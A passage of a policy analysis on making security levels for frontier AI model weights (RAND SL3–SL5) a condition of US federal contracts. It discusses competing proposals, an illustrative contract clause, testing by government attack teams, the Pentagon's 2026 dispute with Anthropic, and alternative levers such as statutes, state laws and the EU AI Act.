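Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a different kind of contract condition in a letter to the president dated 11 May 2026. Developers would have to complete a government evaluation of a new model and receive a "greenlight" for its release before they could get federal contracts. The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers, would have at least an advisory role. The rule would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million in a year on compute for training frontier models or earned at least $500 million a year from AI.

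Such a review doesn't check how well the developer guards the weights, as a security requirement would, and a model that fails it is still on the developer's servers. Americans for Responsible Innovation recognizes part of this gap. Its letter cites an April 2026 case in which unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it recommends incident reporting because checks before release aren't enough. The group also lists Section 1513 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, so it evidently supports security rules, but its letter doesn't set a security level.

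The idea of using contracts this way is older than RAND's scale. In July 2023, the Washington think tank CNAS recommended that the government require AI and cloud companies to adopt a set of best practices for frontier models as a condition of its contracts (CNAS, 2023). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Banks–Gillibrand bill, S. 5601, as combining new reporting requirements with guidance that remains voluntary.

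| Proposal | What a company must do to get government business | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| SecureAI | Hold a security authorization suited to the agency's use | Up to SL5 |
| SAFE-AI | Nothing extra; the law covers developers in any case | About SL3 and SL4 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Pass a review of what the model can do | None |
| CNAS | Adopt best practices for frontier models | None |
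| Section 1513 | Follow a Defense Department framework, once it is in force | None |
| S. 5601 | Report its security measures with each bid and every 90 days | None |
| Nevo's national sprint | Nothing yet; the government could later require or reward adoption | SL5 |
| SL5 Task Force draft | Nothing; it is a standard that a contract could cite | SL5 |

Of these, only SecureAI makes SL4 or SL5 a condition of federal business. People who support SL5 don't necessarily support requiring it in contracts. Nevo, for example, wants the government to create the option first and decide later.

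### What the clause covers

The clause first needs a trigger that determines when it applies. A spending threshold like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests is easy to check, and CNA reports that California uses a similar one for safety reporting. But spending doesn't show which of a company's models are dangerous. The NSA's designation of "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 order would be more precise, though only participating developers have to respond to it, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, so a company could avoid the trigger by not participating.

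A sensible compromise would use spending to decide which developers must submit models for evaluation, and the evaluation results to decide which models need protection. If a model were found to greatly help with cyberattacks, its weights would require a higher security level. That requirement should end once a model with published weights performs as well.

The drafters must also decide whether the clause requires an outcome, such as stopping most OC4 operations, or a list of measures. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers this choice for frontier AI regulation. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but leave companies unsure what to do. The paper recommends that regulators start mostly with principles, supervise compliance closely, and add rules as they gain experience.

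A contract probably needs specific rules from the start, because a company has to know what it's pricing and a court can't easily decide whether a promise to stop "most" operations was false. The clause could use a fixed list of requirements for SL3, where experts mostly agree, and require both a list and demonstrated results for SL4 and SL5. It should cite a dated edition of each standard, because the SL5 draft will change.

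The clause should cover every usable copy of the model in all five of RAND's settings. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only training, research and internal use. If the clause also covers the public service, the developer might have to withhold its best model from the public and sell a weaker one until suitable hardware exists.

### Suppliers, dates and penalties

A cloud company that holds a copy of the weights should have to meet the same security level as the developer. A chip maker holds no weights, so a security level makes little sense for it, but it should have to supply evidence of how its chips resist tampering and who handled them in transit. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep lists of approved manufacturers, reassess their suppliers continuously and pass requirements down to the suppliers' own subcontractors. New chip features take years to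 arrive, so checking compliance only at the final deadline would reveal too late that they had not been ordered.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest government involvement through classified contracts as one remedy for the limits of private vetting. An agency buying a model for classified use could offer that involvement in return for the required level of security.

CMMC gives a company 180 days to close permitted gaps, and a contract requiring a security level could handle deadlines the same way. According to the office of the DoD's chief information officer, the company holds a conditional status during that time. Its final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, but lapses if the company fails to reaffirm its compliance each year.

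But CMMC also shows how a deadline can fail. Its second phase was due to begin on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That month the Department of Defense (2026) told contracting officers to work with the offices they buy for to remove or revise CMMC requirements in new and existing contracts. Contractors must still protect sensitive information, but the timetable for checking that they do is on hold. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to businesses' difficulty in meeting standards that already applied. The government is likely to move a deadline if enough important suppliers miss it, and for frontier models three or four may be enough.

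OMB's memorandum on "unbiased" AI is a useful precedent for penalties. It asks agencies to make compliance material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. A company that lies about its security risks legal action as well as losing the contract. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to meet them.

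Security waivers need tighter limits than the Pentagon sets on changes to its standard "unbiased" AI language. MeriTalk reports that parts of the department may adapt that language to the complexity and risk of each purchase. An office that accepts a biased chatbot doesn't expose other agencies to it, but if one office lets a developer keep its weights at SL2, every other agency that relies on the secrecy of those weights loses protection too.

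### Testing resistance to a state

SecureAI requires a higher security level than SAFE-AI, but its test is weaker. Private firms chosen by the developer do the assessment, even in the SL5 tier, and commercial testers can't fully imitate an operation that a state makes a top priority. Under SAFE-AI, the NSA or CISA could supply the attackers for the test. A clause that requires SL4 or SL5 should use government testers as well.

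Those testers should work separately from the office that buys the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic are in a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude, and Anthropic was not included in the May 2026 agreements. An office in such a dispute could use a failed security test as leverage, or appear to. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that capability reviewers step aside when their agency is in a contract dispute or lawsuit with the developer, and the same rule would suit security testers.

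A failed break-in is weak evidence of security, even when the team attempting it is capable and fair. If each attack independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that n attacks in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n. A developer with a 50 per cent chance of losing its weights in each test would have only a 6 per cent chance of passing four quarterly tests in a row, so a year of testing would probably expose it. With a 20 per cent chance of losing them in each test, it would pass all four 41 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 10 per cent, the government would need to see 29 failed attacks in a row, which would take more than seven years at four a year.

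The tests are also much smaller than the operations they simulate. A test with twenty people working for three months involves five person-years of work, compared with 2,000 for an OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for two years.

The government can partly make up for this by giving its team a head start. Nevo proposes tests that begin with an employee's credentials. The developer could go further and give the team complete control of a server that holds the weights, and the team could then try to get them out. RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5 per cent a year allows about 8.3 gigabytes a month for a two-terabyte model. If the team removes 50 gigabytes in a month, the limit has failed, and nobody needs to guess how a foreign state would have reached the server. If the limit holds, this defence will probably also hold against a state that gains the same control through the network, though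 not necessarily against one that can open the machine.

Tests like this can support a claim to SL4 fairly well, because they check the defences that matter after a break-in. A claim to SL5 would still depend heavily on judgement. A contract should treat a successful attack in a test as a fault to fix, not as proof that the developer lied, because otherwise developers will have a reason to make the tests easy.

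### An example clause

Suppose an agency signs a contract on 1 July 2027 for a frontier model to analyse classified reports. The terms below are invented, and a real contract would need many more pages.

1. **Covered models.** The clause applies to any model supplied under the contract, and to its base model, if the developer spent at least $100 million on training compute in the past year and a government evaluation finds that the model would greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons or AI research.
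2. **Copies.** It covers every usable copy of the weights, including compressed and partly trained versions. The agency is responsible for copies on hardware it controls.
3. **Levels.** The developer meets SL3 at award, SL4 by 1 July 2029 and SL5 by 1 July 2031. It protects its sensitive research at ISL3 from the start.
4. **Early orders.** By 1 July 2028 the developer shows signed agreements for the buildings and chips that SL5 will need.
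5. **Public service.** From 1 July 2031 the developer may offer a covered model to the public only from hardware that the testers accept at SL5.
6. **Tests.** An accredited assessor inspects every year. A government team attacks before each new level takes effect and once a year afterwards. The developer fixes critical faults within 30 days and others within 90.
7. **Suppliers.** Any other company that holds a copy meets the same level. Chip makers supply evidence about design and handling.
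8. **Missed dates.** The developer gets one extension of 180 days for each level. During that time the agency places no new orders and withholds 10 per cent of its payments. It then ends the contract unless the developer has a waiver.
9. **Waivers.** Only the department's deputy secretary may grant one, for a named mission and for at most a year, after telling Congress why.
10. **Reports.** The developer reports any suspected theft within 72 hours, and a senior executive certifies compliance every year.
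11. **End of the duty.** The required level lapses for a model once one with published weights matches it in government tests.

On the SL5 Task Force's timetable, a developer could reach SL5 by mid-2030 at the latest, and the clause's SL5 date allows an extra year. The SL4 date is more of a guess, because it depends on how quickly confidential computing becomes routine. If the contract ends before July 2031, the agency has to repeat the remaining dates in the next contract.

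### Three developers under the clause

Suppose a developer meets every date in the contract. In 2027 it lists its copies of the two-terabyte model, finds nine, and deletes four. The government team starts with a researcher's account that can remove one gigabyte a month. After three months the team has 3 gigabytes, or 0.15 per cent of the model, so the control works. In 2028 a model with published weights catches up with the original model, and the security level required for the original lapses. The clause still applies to the newer model that the agency now uses.

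In 2029 the developer passes the server test and reaches SL4. By July 2031 its best model runs in an isolated building, where the agency's analysts also work. No hardware on sale can serve the public at SL5, so the developer's other customers get a smaller model. The developer has complied with the clause, but its weights had only SL3 protection for the first two years, so an intelligence service may already have stolen an older model.

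Another developer misses the SL4 date because its new chips will arrive eight months late, in March 2030. Its extension runs out on 28 December 2029. If the contract is worth $200 million over five years, the agency withholds about $2 million during the extension, a trivial amount for a company with billions in revenue. Losing new orders is a bigger penalty, especially if other agencies copy the rule. In December the agency has to choose between losing a model its analysts use every day and asking for a waiver. A three-month waiver is reasonable, since the chips are on their way and the other SL4 measures are working.

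If the developer had never ordered the chips it needs for SL5, the agency would find out in July 2028, three years before the SL5 deadline, and would have time to prepare a replacement. If an executive had certified SL4 while knowing that an unprotected copy remained on a research cluster, the agency should refer the case to the Justice Department.

The remaining developer has no federal contract. The agency buys a report-analysis program from a software company, which uses the developer's model on a third company's cloud. Legal 500 points out that under the General Services Administration's new clause, contractors may be responsible for a model they don't control, so they depend on its provider to tell them about changes and incidents. Under a weight-security clause, the software company would also have to certify the security of research clusters it can't enter, and its business may be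 too small to persuade the developer to spend hundreds of millions of dollars securing them.

Under SecureAI's central authorization, the government would test the developer once and publish its status, so a reseller would only need to look it up. If the developer lost its authorization, every reseller would have to stop taking new federal orders for the model that same day. A developer that didn't want to be tested would have to tell its resellers to stop offering the model to agencies, because selling through them wouldn't avoid the clause.

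## Arguments for and against using contracts to demand the highest level

The case for making SL5 a contract condition has four premises:

1. Developers left to themselves spend too little on security, because the public bears much of the harm from a theft and rivals who skimp on security gain speed.
2. The government can change this through its contracts, without a new licensing law.
3. Federal business is worth enough to developers that they would accept the condition to keep it.
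4. Demanding SL5 brings it nearer than demanding a lower level would.

Someone could accept the first three and still want a contract condition that requires only SL3 or SL4. Someone who thinks developers would give up federal business rather than comply might want a statute instead.

### Why developers may spend too little

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. Agencies and industry groups introduced most of the rules because they thought companies wouldn't spend enough on security otherwise. For example, more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. An attack on one could hurt thousands of people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so the owner stands to lose less than the public does.

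The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a theft over two years by 30 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the measures save it $1.5 billion on average, and it has no financial reason to buy them. If the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the measures save $7.5 billion in total and are well worth buying. (All these numbers are invented.)

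A developer may lose very little if a state steals its model. It loses no customers when an intelligence service uses the model to find flaws in foreign networks, but it might lose many if a criminal publishes the weights. Developers therefore have stronger commercial reasons to stop criminals than to stop states, and underinvestment in security is probably worst at SL4 and SL5.

Some of the harm could also exceed what a developer could pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is about AI incidents in general, not theft in particular. But a company can lose only what it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a theft does ten or a hundred times that much damage.

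Competition gives developers another reason to avoid security measures that slow their research. If two developers both adopt measures that slow them by a month a year, neither falls behind, but if only one does, it loses a month to its rival. Each therefore has a reason to avoid the measures whatever the other does. Mitch and colleagues mention former employees of frontier developers who said security was lax because the companies didn't want to slow down. A shared requirement would remove this pressure, but only if each company trusted that its rivals were meeting it.

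On the other side, weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and the large developers have the money and expertise to protect them. Several have published security frameworks, and some of their engineers are helping to draft the SL5 standard, so they clearly invest something in security. Mitch and colleagues also point out that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious public harm, so nobody can say whether the $20 billion in the example is much too high or much too low. The argument gives good reason to think developers underinvest in security against states, but it doesn't show that SL5 is the right amount to buy.

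### What contracts can do without a licensing law

President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. Tillipman argues that purchasing rules can have much the same effect as licensing. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't regulate private sales, but vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

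FedRAMP and CMMC became conditions of doing business with the government, but neither started that way. FedRAMP began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. CMMC grew out of a 2010 executive order on how the government handles sensitive unclassified information.

These precedents support using contracts less than they seem to. Accessibility spread to commercial products because making separate versions was expensive, but cloud providers often found it worthwhile to build separate, better-protected services for government. An AI developer could likewise give extra protection only to the copy of its weights that serves the government, unless the contract clause covered every copy.

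Tillipman observes that contractors lobby, protest and sue over terms they dislike but rarely stop selling to the government. Industry pressure narrowed CMMC and delayed it for years. The June order went through a similar fight, and the period in which developers would give the government early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. If this pattern holds, most developers would try to weaken an SL5 condition rather than give up government contracts.

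The law also limits what the government can demand through contracts. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta found that procurement law probably didn't let the president require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A developer might make a similar objection to a rule about a research cluster that no agency uses. The government could answer that someone who breaks into that cluster can alter the model the agency buys. This justifies protecting the cluster against tampering better than against theft, because theft leaves the agency's model unchanged. Using contracts can avoid the need for a licensing law, but the legally safest version would still need Congress to authorize the condition, as it partly did for the Pentagon in Section 1513.

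### What federal business is worth

In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, but it did not promise to spend that much. The table compares the $200 million maximum with revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, as if the department had spent all of it in one year. It leaves out Google and xAI because they belong to larger companies, whose total revenue is a poor measure of what their models earn.

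| Developer | Revenue measure | Amount | $200 million as a share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% | Annual accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic | Twelve months to 30 September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.6% | Company figure, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67 billion | 0.3% | Company figure, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | 0.5% | Unnamed source |
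| OpenAI | Annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.4% | Unnamed sources |

The Anthropic figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the same filing by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. The November figure, from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), combines subscriptions with a projection from recent use, so it isn't money OpenAI has already earned. The differences between these measures hardly matter here, because the award is less than 1 per cent of revenue on any of the 2026 figures.

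The government had much more leverage when the companies were small. A $200 million contract would have equalled 52 per cent of Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million. By 2026, contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Profit is a better guide than revenue to what a developer would pay to keep a contract. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, according to thezvi. At that margin, a $200 million contract would yield about $22 million in profit. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 people, which would cost $40 million a year at $400,000 per person. A developer that cared only about this contract's profit wouldn't hire the team, let alone pay for an SL5 data centre.

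Federal spending on AI could grow a lot and still be small compared with Anthropic's revenue. If agencies spent 1 per cent of their $760 billion contract budget on frontier models and divided it equally among four developers, each would get $1.9 billion a year, which is under 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter.

Developers may also want federal work for reasons other than profit. It could bring them intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, and a reputation that reassures banks and hospitals. A company that already wants to reach SL4 might welcome such a contract. But these benefits would have to be very large to make up for an SL5 programme that cost billions and slowed research, so direct federal business alone probably can't persuade developers to reach SL5.

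### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government showed how far it would go to make one developer accept a contract term. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic held one of the $200 million agreements and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

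On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in department work.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud until shortly before the dispute. Removing it meant replacing a tool that many defence staff preferred. A supplier in that position has some leverage of its own, though less once the Pentagon finds replacements.

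#### The business Anthropic lost

The best early estimates come from statements Anthropic made in its lawsuits. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, finance chief Krishna Rao said hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk. He said the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for relief, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize the potential harm.

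AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, an automated news summary, lists specific losses. One customer paused a $15 million deal, and another cut a $10 million deal in half. Two financial companies refused to close deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. Anthropic also lowered its forecast of recurring public-sector revenue for 2026 from more than $500 million to about $350 million. These details are second-hand, but they fit Rao's claim that the damage reached well beyond the Pentagon.

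Anthropic's revenue grew despite the ban, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it reached nearly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The growth rates in The Straits Times imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the ban. Growth slowed to about 47 per cent in the third quarter, which thezvi blames mainly on weaker models and stronger competition. Hindustan Times reports that the company later raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever.

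The ban may still have cost Anthropic a lot despite this growth. If Anthropic lost $3 billion to the ban in the first nine months of 2026, it would otherwise have earned about $36 billion instead of $33 billion, and either total would look like extraordinary growth.

#### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

In August a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic. One of the laws defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court held that openly enforcing contractual limits in good faith didn't meet that definition. Nolan reports that the court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals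 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public views. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law covers hostile or deceptive conduct, not honest enforcement of a contract.

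The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number of cases to base a prediction on.

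#### What the dispute shows about leverage

A frontier developer can give up its Pentagon business and keep growing, which counts against the idea that developers would accept almost anything to keep federal contracts.

But Anthropic refused over what it saw as a matter of principle, whereas a security condition would require it to spend money on something it already says it wants. The company might well accept SL4 on terms that covered part of the cost, but nobody can infer whether it would from a dispute about surveillance and weapons. The ban's effect on sales is also unclear because, as Tillipman notes, a court had temporarily blocked both the designation and the wider ban by June.

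The dispute also showed that the government can threaten a developer's sales to other customers, not only its sales to the government. Rao's estimate of the total loss was several times his estimate for Pentagon work, because contractors might stop using Claude elsewhere too. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, according to Financial Express, and many large American companies do some federal work. The National Law Review says contractors can't easily tell whether the ban covers uses such as accounting software that runs on Claude, so some may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

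A security condition that reached every model used in federal work could create the same kind of pressure, and it would give the government much more leverage than a $200 million contract does. Other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and Tillipman thinks this partly explains why they welcomed the voluntary June order. Even so, a loss of several billion dollars in sales is smaller than the tens of billions that Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost. The leverage looks sufficient for SL3 and probably for much of SL4, but not for an unfunded SL5 requirement.

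### Whether demanding more brings more

Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict terms could deter developers from an opt-in scheme. They rate their own design for a contract condition as medium on the security it would achieve, likely compliance, and keeping the burden on industry low. The condition could set strict standards for the most sensitive government uses, but it would cover only companies that chose to take part. The ratings are judgements, and the team interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers, who would know best what might drive their companies away.

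Rough numbers illustrate how much the security level could matter. Suppose the chance of preventing theft of a developer's weights for two years is 9 per cent with ordinary security, 38 per cent at SL4 and 85 per cent at SL5. The SL5 figure is based on the optimists' estimate of 80 to 90 per cent, and the other two are invented.

If 90 per cent of developers accepted an SL4 condition and reached that level, the average chance across all developers would be about 35 per cent. An SL5 condition would do better only if more than about 35 per cent of developers both accepted it and reached SL5. On this measure, the SL5 condition could be the better choice even if most developers rejected it.

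The answer changes if the government wants to keep a national lead. Suppose three American developers have equally good models, so a rival needs to steal only one of them. The chance that nobody steals any of the three within two years would be as follows, if the risks are independent:

| Condition | Who complies | Chance that all three keep their weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | All three | 5% |
| SL5 | One, while two keep ordinary security | Under 1% |
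| SL5 | All three | 61% |

The number of developers who accept a security condition matters as much as how strict it is. An SL5 condition that two of the three developers refuse is worse than an SL4 condition that all three accept. But even if every developer met SL4, a plan that needs two years of exclusive control would still be very unlikely to succeed, which is the best reason not to settle for SL4 permanently.

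A demand for SL5 could also affect what developers can buy. They can meet SL3 mostly with existing products, so a contract that required only SL3 would give a chip maker no reason to design the hardware that SL5 needs. If several large customers had to reach SL5 by a fixed date, the chip maker could expect them to order that hardware. This only works if suppliers believe the date will hold, and the Pentagon's suspension of CMMC's second phase in July 2026 gives them a reason to wait.

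Supporters of the SL5 condition have three replies to the worry that it would drive developers away. The first is to phase in the deadlines. A developer could sign at SL3 and have several years to reach SL5, so it wouldn't need to refuse the contract at the start. But the developer might refuse later, when the agency relies on its model and would find it harder to leave. The example clause's early deadline for chip and building orders would reduce this risk.

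Public funding addresses the cost more directly. A $20 billion data centre costs as much as 100 contracts at the Pentagon's 2025 ceiling, so the government would have to pay for most of it some other way. If it did, developers would have little financial reason to refuse, though SL5 would still slow their research. The funding would then persuade developers more than the contract did, and the contract would mainly specify what the government got for its money.

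If four developers shared that data centre, it would cost them $5 billion each, and the government could own the building, as Nevo proposes. But putting four companies' best models in one place would make it an exceptionally attractive target, and the companies would have to trust that nobody could get from one company's section into another's. A shared site would suit finished models for government use better than day-to-day research, which developers have more reason to keep separate.

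Demanding SL5 immediately and without funding would probably drive developers away or lead the government to grant waivers. Demanding it with realistic deadlines and public funding is more likely to speed progress toward SL5 than permanently requiring only SL3 or SL4, because it gives suppliers a reason to start work that will take a long time.

### The burden on smaller companies

Strict security costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue than a large one. The 100-person security team would cost Anthropic about 0.1 per cent of its revenue over the twelve months to September 2026. A new developer that had spent $100 million on computing power but earned only $20 million would have to spend twice its revenue on the same team.

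Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could favor companies with more resources and keep new ones out of the market. Large developers might support a strict condition partly for that reason. Such a condition could also leave agencies with fewer suppliers, which would make each supplier harder to replace if it missed a security deadline.

A spending threshold would exempt most small AI companies, but not the new developer in this example. Grants or access to a government facility would be a better way to help it than a lower standard, because its weights could be as dangerous if stolen as those of a large rival. Lowering the standard for small companies would also show thieves which companies are easier to steal from.

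### Compliance on paper

A company can hold a security certificate and still be insecure. The payment card industry requires businesses that handle card data to meet a common security standard, and some of them use approved scanning tools to check their systems. Mitch and colleagues describe tests in which some scanners did not consistently find known flaws. Although the standard was probably reasonable, this poor checking allowed some businesses to receive certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses.

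Having too few inspectors can cause the same problem. The number of federal staff investigating breaches of health-record rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. At one point only 60 investigators remained. A review also found the audits too narrow to show whether health companies were protecting patients' electronic records.

FedRAMP struggled to process the growing number of cloud companies seeking approval, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting. Slow SL5 assessments would create the same temptation. An agency might keep using a popular model under a temporary exception while the developer waited for an inspector, and the exception could easily remain in place for as long as the model was in use.

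These cases involve thousands of companies, whereas only a few frontier developers would need SL4 or SL5 assessments. The government could inspect each one closely and have its own teams attempt break-ins. On the other hand, state attackers are much harder to imitate than criminals who steal card numbers, so assessors could more easily get an SL5 certification wrong. Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which of the schemes they studied had produced the best security, because companies publish too little about their security. It would be sensible for assessors in an AI scheme to record their findings, including successful test attacks, from the beginning.

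### Officials might use the condition for other ends

A security condition would give officials a power over developers that they might use for purposes other than preventing theft. An administration that disliked a company's politics could fail it on a disputed test, delay its assessment or refuse it a waiver that a friendlier company would get.

This worry has already arisen in the Anthropic dispute. Judge Lin found retaliation, but the appeals court found that the record in its own case didn't show any. Judge Henderson warned that the majority's interpretation would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful terms officials dislike. The National Law Review adds that ordinary product features could now count as supply-chain risks, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay or a developer's ability to change an application through an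 update.

The full appeals court may still narrow the ruling. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, the government will have more leverage to impose security conditions, whether good or bad.

Officials can also act outside the contract system. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mint. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. Tillipman notes that the president's June memorandum on military and intelligence AI also tells agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, even those that are only subcontractors.

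These existing powers weaken the objection somewhat, because an administration that wants to punish a developer can do so without a weight-security clause. A clause that named a published standard might even constrain officials more than a broad finding of "supply chain risk" does, because the developer could show that it had met the standard.

How easily officials could abuse a security condition depends on its design. Tillipman points out that developers have no guaranteed way to challenge the NSA's decision about a model under the June order's secret threshold. She recommends a public standard, accredited assessors outside the agencies, and a confidential annex for information about threats. The same arrangement would suit a security condition, which should also give developers reasons for a failed assessment and an appeal to someone outside the agency that buys their models. Some evidence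 from government attack tests would have to stay secret, so a determined official could still abuse the condition.

### Other levers

The government could also protect model weights through statutes, export controls or subsidies. State and European rules already apply to many of the same companies.

| Lever | Which developers it reaches | How strict it could be about weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
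| Federal contract condition | Those that sell to agencies, directly or through others | Up to SL5, if they stay | Developers can leave |
| Federal statute | Every developer above a threshold | Up to SL5, with fines or a halt to training | Needs Congress |
| State laws | Large developers with business in the state | Mostly disclosure so far | States can't supply intelligence or classified testing |
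| EU AI Act and code of practice | Those that sell in the EU | Strong against criminals and insiders | Less clear about top-priority state attacks |
| Export controls on weights | Those that send models abroad | Can block a transfer completely | No duty to prevent theft at home |
| Direct subsidy | Those that accept the money | Can pay for SL5 | Developers can decline it |

Mitch and colleagues rate a federal statute high for both security and compliance, the best of any approach they considered, but low for limiting the burden on industry. A statute would bind even developers that sell nothing to the government. It would also directly address the competitive pressure to skimp on security, because developers would know that their rivals had to follow the same rule.

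The history of the electricity industry supports binding security requirements. For years an industry body ran a voluntary scheme for reliability and security, but some companies didn't follow it fully. One weak utility could endanger the rest of the grid, much as one careless AI developer could let thieves take a model as good as everyone else's. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress gave the body power to penalize companies that broke the standards. It would be better to bind AI developers before a comparable failure.

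State laws such as Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act don't depend on federal purchasing. California's requires large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized copying or changes, but it lets them choose the level of protection. Publication won't get any developer to SL5, though it may embarrass a careless company into improving, and it gives a federal buyer something to check.

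The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories set a security goal close to SL3, covering at least non-state outside attackers and disloyal insiders. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its maximum fine in the following year would be roughly $1 billion or more. That gives the EU more financial leverage over the company than a $200 million contract gives the Pentagon.

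Export controls suit the problem less well. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a control on the weights of the most capable closed models, then dropped it in May. Such a rule can stop a developer from placing weights in a foreign data centre, or allow it only if the building is secure, but it can't stop a spy from copying the weights from a server in California.

Subsidies are the least coercive option and the most expensive. They would help most with chips, secure enclosures and buildings, which developers may not want to be the first to pay for. They do little to influence a developer that could afford better security but doesn't want to slow down.

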